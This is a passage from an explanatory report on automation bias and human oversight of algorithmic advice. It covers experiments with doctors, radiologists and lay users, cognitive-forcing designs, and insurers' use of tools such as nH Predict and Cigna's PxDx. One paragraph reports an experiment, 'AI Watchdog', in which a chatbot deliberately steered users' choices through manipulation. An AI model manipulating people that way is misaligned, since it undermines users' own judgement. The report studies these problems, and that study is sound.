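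That would also help to explain why these doctors' results differ from those of the doctors in Pakistan. Even a qualified physician may have no firm first diagnosis in a difficult written case, and may then accept a fluent recommendation. On this account, knowing about the disease protects people against wrong advice more than knowing about the AI does. The studies of experience are not conclusive, because nobody can assign experience at random and senior doctors also differ from students in other ways.

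Physicians can assess a case correctly and still act on wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents in a simulation that used written descriptions of breast-imaging cases. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, the residents still changed what they would do for the patient to fit a wrong AI estimate. More senior residents were much less likely to be swayed, but the size of that difference is very uncertain because only 20 people took part.

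### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Unlike the participants in most of these trials, physicians in practice see their patients again. Repeated experience of an AI system's failures might therefore correct misplaced trust where a course had not. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online.

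Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

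In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Vinas and colleagues take the difference, 50, as the correct rating. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
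| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat, and they still believed the labels at the end. As a result, they withheld the effective drug from many patients who would have benefited and believed that the useless drug worked.

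Following the labels also distorted the evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 14 of the others would recover, because more of the first group had received an effective drug. A physician who counted recoveries by label, without allowing for who had been treated, would conclude that the AI's labels were correct.

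Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may have been reasonable. Physicians normally work with classifications that other people have validated, and their training discourages them from departing from protocol without a strong reason. These physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was experimental. The sample was also small. Among 60 patients, with 27 treated in one group and 17 in the other, chance could easily produce a 15-point difference in recovery rates. A physician who initially believed the labels could reasonably still partly believe them at the end.

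The results for the useless drug are harder to excuse. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and could see most of them recover anyway, yet rated the drug at 47 for that group. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported roughly that figure and neglected the patients who got better without treatment. This mistake does not depend on AI. Vinas's team found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with members of the public, who were not told that the labels came from an AI. That fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that the source of wrong information matters less than people think.

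In the first experiment, neither the physicians' self-reported attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability predicted how far they followed its labels when deciding whom to treat. Self-reported attitudes are a crude measure, and the setting was artificial, with a single yes-or-no decision and no medical history to consult. But if the result holds in clinics, a hospital could not assume that its more sceptical doctors would oversee AI more carefully.

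Individual physicians cannot detect some failures, however alert they are. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it routinely without recognising how poor it was, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. Training physicians cannot replace the work needed to detect such a problem, which requires the hospital or vendor to collect the outcomes of thousands of patients and compare them with the system's predictions.

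## Doctors and lay users who decide before seeing the AI's answer

Warnings and courses rely on overseers remembering to check each case. Designers can instead build in a step that interrupts quick, automatic answers at the moment of decision, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Examples include a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis, or a requirement that the doctor first rule out an alternative.

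Before AI advice was common, medical researchers tested training against cognitive errors, with mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors and how to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors. In both studies, people had to remember to use what they had learned. Software can remove that need by requiring users to decide before they see the AI's answer.

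### Three ways to hold back the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) designed three such procedures for AI advice. They reasoned that people seldom evaluate each recommendation, because it is hard work, and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is any good.

In one design, users gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind. A disagreement should make them curious about the AI's reasons. In a second, users waited 30 seconds for the suggestion and would probably form a guess in the meantime to test it against. In the third, the suggestion appeared only if users clicked a button. People who ask for advice may read it more attentively and are less likely to resist it out of irritation.

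*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats cognitive forcing as a change in how much effort thinking takes. This fits Dell'Acqua's model, in which recruiters follow a good AI to save effort. Someone who has already worked out an answer saves much less effort by following the AI. But a user in a hurry can enter a careless first answer to get to the AI's advice.

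### Finding the carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested the designs on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. The figures below are for picking the ingredient.

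| Share of answers | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance, by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting or asking for the AI's answer. On the full task, which included choosing the substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

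Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. If people did 19 points better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but only one point better across all meals, they must have done about five points worse where it was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct predictions. At these rates, forcing would improve accuracy only if more than about one output in five were wrong. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, people would get about four fewer answers right in every hundred. These are rough estimates from rounded averages.

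### Who disliked forcing, and who benefited

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not trust them significantly less or feel significantly less willing to use them. The claim rests on correlations showing that participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust it less. This may be because effective designs are unpleasant, or because people who catch a system's mistakes rightly think less of it.

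Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among those above the median, forcing cut over-reliance from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, but that drop was not statistically significant. The second group probably started lower because they more often chose an ingredient that was neither the right one nor the AI's.

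The researchers worry that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think, and so widens the gap between them and others. That may be true of the full task. When the AI was wrong, scores rose from 2% to 11% among people who like to think, but only from 3% to 6% among the others. But both groups improved significantly, and by similar amounts, at identifying the ingredient, so the worry is unproven.

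### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw an AI's recommendation before classifying each sound. The other half gave an answer and a confidence rating first, then saw the recommendation and could revise both.

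The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every AI recommendation was wrong. In the last block, participants who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who decided first. Because the recommendations were all wrong, these error rates of 35% and 48% are also the rates of over-reliance.

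The experiment shows that deciding first failed to protect people from an AI that had stopped working, but it doesn't show that deciding first does harm. Participants varied so much that the gap between the two groups in the last block is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. The groups' results changed differently across the blocks (p = 0.037), but were almost the same when averaged over the whole experiment.

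Participants who decided first gave up some of their better answers after seeing the AI's. Their first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the final answers participants gave with the AI. Yet participants lost confidence in their first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system. Deciding first could have made this worse, because a person who has committed to an answer experiences each disagreement as a contradiction.

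After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% did.

### What might reconcile the two experiments

Deciding first can only help people who can judge the case unaided, and both groups could, at least partly. Without help, the lay participants found the right ingredient in 49% of the difficult meals, when guessing would have found it in about 10%, and the doctors' own answers were better than their final ones. So a lack of ability doesn't explain why forcing people to decide first helped one group and not the other.

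A more likely explanation is the kind of error the AI made. In the meal experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and a user could see from the photograph that one was missing. A doctor who disagreed about a heart sound could only replay the recording. In the first three blocks, seven of the AI's ten errors were false alarms about normal hearts. A doctor who hears nothing unusual can't easily rule out having missed a faint murmur, particularly with little experience. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience.

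An experiment with trainee teachers fits this explanation. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) asked students at a Chinese university to choose a teaching plan and a rationale for each of 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI recommendations contained an error that conflicted with the scenario. One, for instance, was based on the inference that a quiet pupil was disengaged, although the pupil in the scenario took notes and finished tasks.

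When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who decided first chose correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. Those who decided first did about as well as a separate group without AI. When the recommendation was good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deciding first therefore seems to have improved trainees' judgement rather than made them suspicious of all advice. However, half of the advice was bad. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, deciding first would add less than one correct answer in every hundred.

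People also differ in how firmly they stick to a first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who decided before seeing the AI's answer changed only 5% of the answers the AI disagreed with. On the findings with the clearest correct answers, they were right more often than the other radiologists when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Across all findings, the AI alone was right 94% of the time and both groups of radiologists about 90%, so those who decided first were often sticking to a worse answer. They took no longer over each image, which answers a common objection to deciding first.

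Lay people judging mock criminal cases became less accurate after seeing an AI's incorrect assessment. In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 74 people read witness statements and gave a verdict before seeing an AI assessment that contradicted the evidence. The number who were right fell from 49 (66%) before they saw the assessment to 32 (43%) afterwards. Of the 42 who were not right afterwards, ten adopted the AI's verdict and 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. The final screen may have encouraged this, because it had buttons to confirm or modify the AI's assessment but no option to keep one's own.

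The radiologists may have held on to their answers because they were experienced professionals doing their usual work. The procedure works poorly when people stick to their first answer despite good advice, or give it up too easily when the advice is bad.

Making people work harder doesn't solve this either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A short warning at the moment of manipulation cut the share of choices that followed the chatbot's steering from 72% to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the share was 63%, which was not significantly different from the share with no warning. People who saw the short warning were no better at flagging manipulation than those who saw none, so the warning changed their choices without making them noticeably more aware of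 manipulation. The paper also cites an experiment on mental health emergencies in which cognitive forcing failed to counter a biased AI.

### A lower threshold for saying yes

All of these experiments count correct answers, which can miss some of the ways advice affects people. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone. Others saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, in some cases with an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. A final group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation.

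Benk and Miller used signal detection theory to calculate each person's sensitivity and threshold for saying yes. The threshold is:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of real themes that a person reports, F is the share of absent themes that they wrongly report, and a lower c means that they need less evidence to say yes. (In the earlier worked example, the threshold was for rejecting the AI's output. This one is for the decision itself.)

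Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold did. Compared with people working alone, it was 0.19 lower for those given only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those given a recommendation and an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those working alone, but they took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation.

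A shift of 0.34 in c can leave the number of errors unchanged. Suppose a person with a sensitivity of 2 judges 100 sets, half of which contain the theme. When c moves from +0.17 to −0.17, the themes they miss fall from about ten to six, and the themes they report that aren't there rise from six to ten, so the total stays at 16. If the task were to judge whether suspects match the evidence, this shift would put four more innocent people under suspicion.

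Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, which goes beyond their data. Their participants were lay people, and "expertise" meant knowing more about the task. That knowledge improved sensitivity but did not change the threshold.

Fogliato and colleagues found something similar in radiologists, using an AI that put a red triangle beside any finding to which it gave a confidence of 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below that cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a much bigger jump than a few points of confidence could justify. Among those who decided first, the jump was from 25% to 40%. Deciding first therefore seems to reduce the influence of a recommendation without removing it. Schlicker and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which does not rule out that their doctors also became more willing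 to call a heart abnormal as the false alarms accumulated.

### Keeping the first answer

If people give up good first answers, an organisation can stop asking them to revise. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. On ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The researchers think this is because people are not good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, so it is better if the outcome doesn't depend on that skill.

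Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the AI is wrong 5% of the time and each person 10% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the first person and the AI disagree on 140, and the second person, who settles those, gets 14 wrong. The first person and the AI make the same mistake in another five, so 19 errors remain, compared with 50 for the AI alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people and AIs tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, such as faint murmurs. The employer also has to pay one person to judge every case and a second to judge about one in seven, which removes much of the saving that usually justifies buying the AI.

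## Health insurers: time limits and targets for agreeing with the algorithm

Participants in the experiments usually had minutes for each case, and nobody penalised them for disagreeing with the AI. Staff who review cases for a health insurer may have less time and may be penalised for disagreeing. UnitedHealth Group, an American insurer, reportedly set staff a target for how closely to follow an algorithm's forecast. At its competitor Cigna, doctors reportedly spent about a second on each refusal that a computer had prepared. Teaching staff about automation bias would not have changed the target or given them more time.

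### A forecast of when a patient goes home

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible belong to a Medicare Advantage plan, which is run by a private insurer. The insurer receives a fixed payment per member, so it gains when it pays for less care. After a fall or a stroke, members may need weeks of expensive rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care for UnitedHealth's plans and other insurers.

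UnitedHealth Group's nH Predict tool uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much therapy they will need and where they will go afterwards. According to the company's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients during their stays. The company says a coordinator can approve more days but can't refuse them. If the coordinator can't establish that further care is necessary, one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, decides.

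On paper this is a strong form of oversight. Two qualified people can depart from the forecast, and only a physician can end coverage.

### The reported target

In 2023 the health news outlet STAT published an investigation of naviHealth, based on internal documents and the accounts of former employees. According to a summary by the Association of Health Care Journalists, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and later narrowed this to 1%. The target made no allowance for differences in patients' health. Even when employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards adds that staff who did not keep almost exactly to the forecast faced dismissal. Former employees told STAT that they risked discipline even if Medicare's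 rules justified a stay longer than the forecast.

Suppose a coordinator has 30 patients, each forecast to stay 17 days, for a total of 510 days. Staying within 3% of that total allows about 15 days either way, and staying within 1% allows about five. A single patient who needs an extra week would make the coordinator miss the 1% target unless others left early.

Even a coordinator with perfect judgement would often miss the target. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but patients' real needs vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. The average for 30 patients would then typically be off by about 1.5 days (8 ÷ √30), or nearly 9% of the forecast. A coordinator who judged every patient perfectly would land within 1% only about 9% of the time, and would overrun the target about 45% of the time. Across tens of thousands of patients the differences would mostly cancel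 out, so 1% could be a fair test of the forecasts for the company as a whole. For one employee's patients, the target mainly rewards ending stays on the forecast date.

A target like this limits how far staff can depart from the algorithm, however often it is wrong. The coordinator may check the patient's notes, notice that the forecast is too short and have formal authority to approve more days, but be unable to use that authority safely.

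### UnitedHealth's reply and the Senate's evidence

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. When patients' families sued in November 2023, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the suit "has no merit". In court the company says that medical directors assess each patient individually, without relying on the tool. Coordinators do use it to help choose when to review whether a stay should continue, although they set the final schedule.

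That detail gives the forecast influence even if no physician ever looks at it. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019 with a forecast stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. (naviHealth did not yet work for UnitedHealth's plans, so another company presumably insured this patient.) The algorithm may have effectively made the decision, or the forecast may only have prompted a review that day, in which a physician independently concluded that the patient no longer qualified. One case can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be how often medical directors let stays continue past the forecast date.

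The subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS. Its most striking figures concern prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it.

| UnitedHealthcare: share of requests refused | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 71.4% |
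| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 83.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

These figures are weaker evidence against nH Predict than they appear. They count refusals to admit patients, whereas the reported target was for how long patients stayed once admitted. Refusals also rose steeply for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool, so something else was probably pushing refusals up, at least there. A refusal rate, like an override rate, also doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong.

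The subcommittee cites media reports about the targets rather than evidence of its own. It concludes from the documents only that insurers "may be pressuring human reviewers" to follow predictive tools in some cases. It adds that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to show up in computer code or official communications. This is plausible, so testing the allegation requires staff records and testimony.

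### The lawsuit in late 2026

A court may now see those records. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because Medicare law overrides them, but allowed claims for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. The dispute is now about whether they did, which is similar to the question in the European SCHUFA case of whether a credit score had in effect decided the loan.

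UnitedHealth resisted handing over records of employees' pay and discipline. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) requires it to produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017, but not the tool's source code. The personnel documents are more useful here than the code, which would show how nH Predict calculates a forecast but not what happened to an employee who ignored one. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that the company must also identify the staff involved in refusals for 300 members of the proposed class.

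The order left open whether nH Predict determines coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies nearly all the allegations and argues that the case should not proceed as a class action. It admits that Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the suit, entered hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle, was receiving physical therapy in early July, and had no coverage for the care he received after the company's refusal. The parties dispute whether he still needed that care.

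Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended one deadline and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The 1% target is therefore still a well-reported allegation that no court has ruled on.

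### Cigna: 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), is much simpler than nH Predict. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it from internal documents and interviews with former employees. PxDx lists tests and treatments, along with the illnesses for which Cigna considers each one appropriate. When a claim doesn't match the list, the computer marks it for refusal and a medical director signs. According to former employees, the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

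The documents show that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The table shows how many full-time reviewers longer reviews would have required, assuming each reviewer works 320 hours in two months.

| Time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
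| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 78 |

The doctors had little time to study difficult claims, even if they spent almost none on the rest. If they had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they would have covered 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. One medical director alone refused 121,000 claims in the two months. At five minutes each, those would have taken about five years of full-time work.

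Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" to describe the process as letting doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Cigna says the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approves. Former Cigna doctors, however, confirmed that they used it to reject claims quickly, and said the figures in the company's spreadsheet were for rejected claims.

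Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, defends it by saying that it identifies claims Cigna already had the right to refuse, that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors, and that everyone benefits from lower costs. A doctor's review would add little but expense if the list were accurate and the diagnosis code contained everything relevant, but a code leaves a lot out. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent to them for refusal lacked even the patient's race and gender.

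Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and found that the test had been medically necessary. Van Terheyden is a physician and was unusually persistent, so his case doesn't show how many other refusals were wrong.

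According to former colleagues, Cigna's doctors worked within a process that left out checking. Automation bias explains why people fail to check when they could and should, so it would be a stretch to apply the term here. Someone who knew all the research could have predicted the result, but preventing it would have required abandoning the batch system.

### When checking costs more than it saves

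Cigna had little financial reason to slow its reviews. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list and expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so Cigna would save money only if nobody opened the files.

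Unlike the employer in Dell'Acqua's model, Cigna gained when its staff did not check the algorithm's output, and patients were the ones harmed by mistakes. Staff training can't resolve this kind of conflict, because the company benefits when staff don't check.

Appeals could make mistakes costly for the insurer too, but few people appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to challenge a PxDx refusal. At that rate, nobody would look again at 285,000 of every 300,000 refusals. The chair of a House of Representatives committee later wrote to Cigna about this, and ProPublica reported that patients who appealed certain refusals of prior authorisation won about 80% of the time. It would be wrong to apply that figure to all PxDx refusals, because it concerns a different kind of decision and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But it is high enough to justify checking a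 random sample of PxDx refusals. The sample would also show reviewers their mistakes, which they otherwise rarely learn about.

Decisions about post-acute care, the treatment that follows a hospital stay, involve more money per case. The Senate subcommittee found a 2022 CVS presentation with estimates for inpatient stays across the company's businesses. Automating 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each, while refusing 225,000 stays had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. With amounts this large, an insurer can easily afford a doctor's time and has far more reason to care what the doctor decides. That may be why the allegations about post-acute care concern targets for agreeing with the algorithm rather than time limits.

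### More cases for fewer reviewers

Employers can also leave reviewers less time for checking without setting a target for agreement. In January 2019, according to the subcommittee, CVS expected prior-authorisation requests in the division covering Medicare Advantage to grow by 16% that year, while the clinical team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220. That is about 28% more requests per reviewer. CVS was developing automation to handle some of the extra work, so each person's workload may have risen by less. CVS told the subcommittee that its technology could not issue a final refusal. Reviewers could see the technology's recommendations, but CVS said it did not direct them to read or rely on these.

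In 2021, UnitedHealthcare considered a tool called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points a doctor or nurse to the relevant evidence in a request. In tests, it cut each review by six to ten minutes. Members of an internal committee asked whether the software might introduce bias and were told that the reviewer was responsible for verifying the evidence. The committee approved the tool. Working faster does no harm if the tool mostly saves reviewers from searching records, but if it overlooks a document, they can find the omission only by doing that search themselves.

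The same committee learned that another UnitedHealthcare model made reviews faster and increased refusals. According to its minutes, refusals increased because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That could be an improvement in accuracy, but the company would need to count wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals to find out.

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports concern among bank leaders that their reviewers grow complacent and miss the mistakes of AI models that are usually right. This suggests the issue extends beyond insurance, but a manager's concern is much weaker evidence than a count of cases per reviewer or of missed errors.

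### Experiments on time pressure

Experiments have not consistently shown that people rely more on automation when they are hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study in which time limits increased reliance and another in which they reduced it. A person in a hurry may accept the advice to save time, or may ignore it because considering it also takes time.

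In their own experiment, the researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Each time, they assessed half the images under a time limit. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the proportion of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires.

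The AI improved performance overall, and time limits did less harm with it than without it. But in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong AI estimate and gave a wrong answer. That 7% counts all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate of over-reliance when the AI was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

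A simple model that the researchers use explains how both can be true. It treats the final answer as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

Suppose an expert correctly estimates 30% and the AI estimates 10%. If the expert gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.35, the final estimate is 23%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. If time pressure raises the weight to 0.45, the final estimate falls to 21%. The researchers would count one reversal in each case, although the error grows from 7 to 9 percentage points. These weights are illustrative. In the experiment, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and for more under time pressure.

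With only 28 participants, the study could have missed a moderate rise in reversals. It also had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some reversals may be due to ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as in several of the radiology studies.

The finding on frequency is little reassurance for insurers. Rosbach and colleagues' experts were hurried, but they still looked at every image and formed a view. The result might apply to a nurse whose reviews have become six minutes shorter, but it can't apply to a doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim, who has no time to form an estimate that the computer could influence.

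### Rules about who decides, and how quickly

American rules on these decisions mostly specify who must make them and on what basis. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica reports that California's regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner there, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds would comply. Maryland's regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirement to be objective and flexible. Both were interpreting general wording as requiring a minimum of effort. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, addresses AI directly and reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed physicians and other qualified professionals, though the medical directors who signed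 Cigna's refusals were already physicians.

In 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage. Insurers can generally use their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. In a memo that February, CMS said that AI may help predict how long a patient will stay, but decisions on medical necessity must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. The subcommittee objected that CMS had not told insurers how to keep the prediction from influencing the person who assesses those circumstances. A target of 1% would plainly conflict with the spirit of the memo, but an auditor who read only the medical file might see only a physician's signature and a clinical reason.

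The subcommittee recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools, and that their internal committees, which are now mandatory, adopt rules to stop those tools from unduly influencing reviewers. It also wanted CMS to audit insurers whose refusals for one type of care rise sharply. Commenters on an earlier rule had asked CMS to make insurers report which software and people were involved in each decision, but the agency concluded that the benefit did not justify the effort. None of these federal measures or proposals limits how many cases a reviewer may handle, sets a minimum time for a refusal, or forbids insurers from rewarding staff for agreeing with an algorithm.

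A minimum review time would be a crude remedy, because some refusals are simple and a reviewer could leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. A ban on agreement targets looks easier to defend, because insurers can instead judge reviewers by whether independent checks uphold their decisions. Regulators could also require insurers to report how many refusals each reviewer issues and how long the reviewer spends on them. Cigna, at least, would need to collect little new data, since it already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

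## Welfare and immigration caseworkers: when disagreeing takes more work

Even without a target like naviHealth's, an agency can discourage staff from disagreeing with an algorithm by requiring a written reason for rejecting its output but not for accepting it. Staff who know about automation bias still have to do this extra work when they disagree. Poland's job centres had this requirement between 2014 and 2019, and the UK Home Office reportedly has it for a tool that recommends immigration enforcement cases.

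### Sorting the unemployed into three profiles

Poland's labour ministry introduced profiling to ration help for unemployed people. A counsellor at the local job centre interviewed each person for a 24-item questionnaire. The software filled in eight items, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, from existing records, and the counsellor chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists. The software combined the points for each answer into two scores, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to work. It then compared the scores with fixed cut-offs and proposed a profile. The shares below come from *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions.

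| Profile | Who it was for | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work soon | 2–5% | Some, such as money to start a business |
| II | People who needed support but looked promising | About two-thirds | The widest range |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness | About 30% | Very little in practice |

The counsellor could choose a different profile from the one proposed, but the unemployed person had no right to appeal. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) quotes one man who did not know which profile he had, or even what the profiles were. The counsellor was therefore the main protection against a wrong result.

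### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

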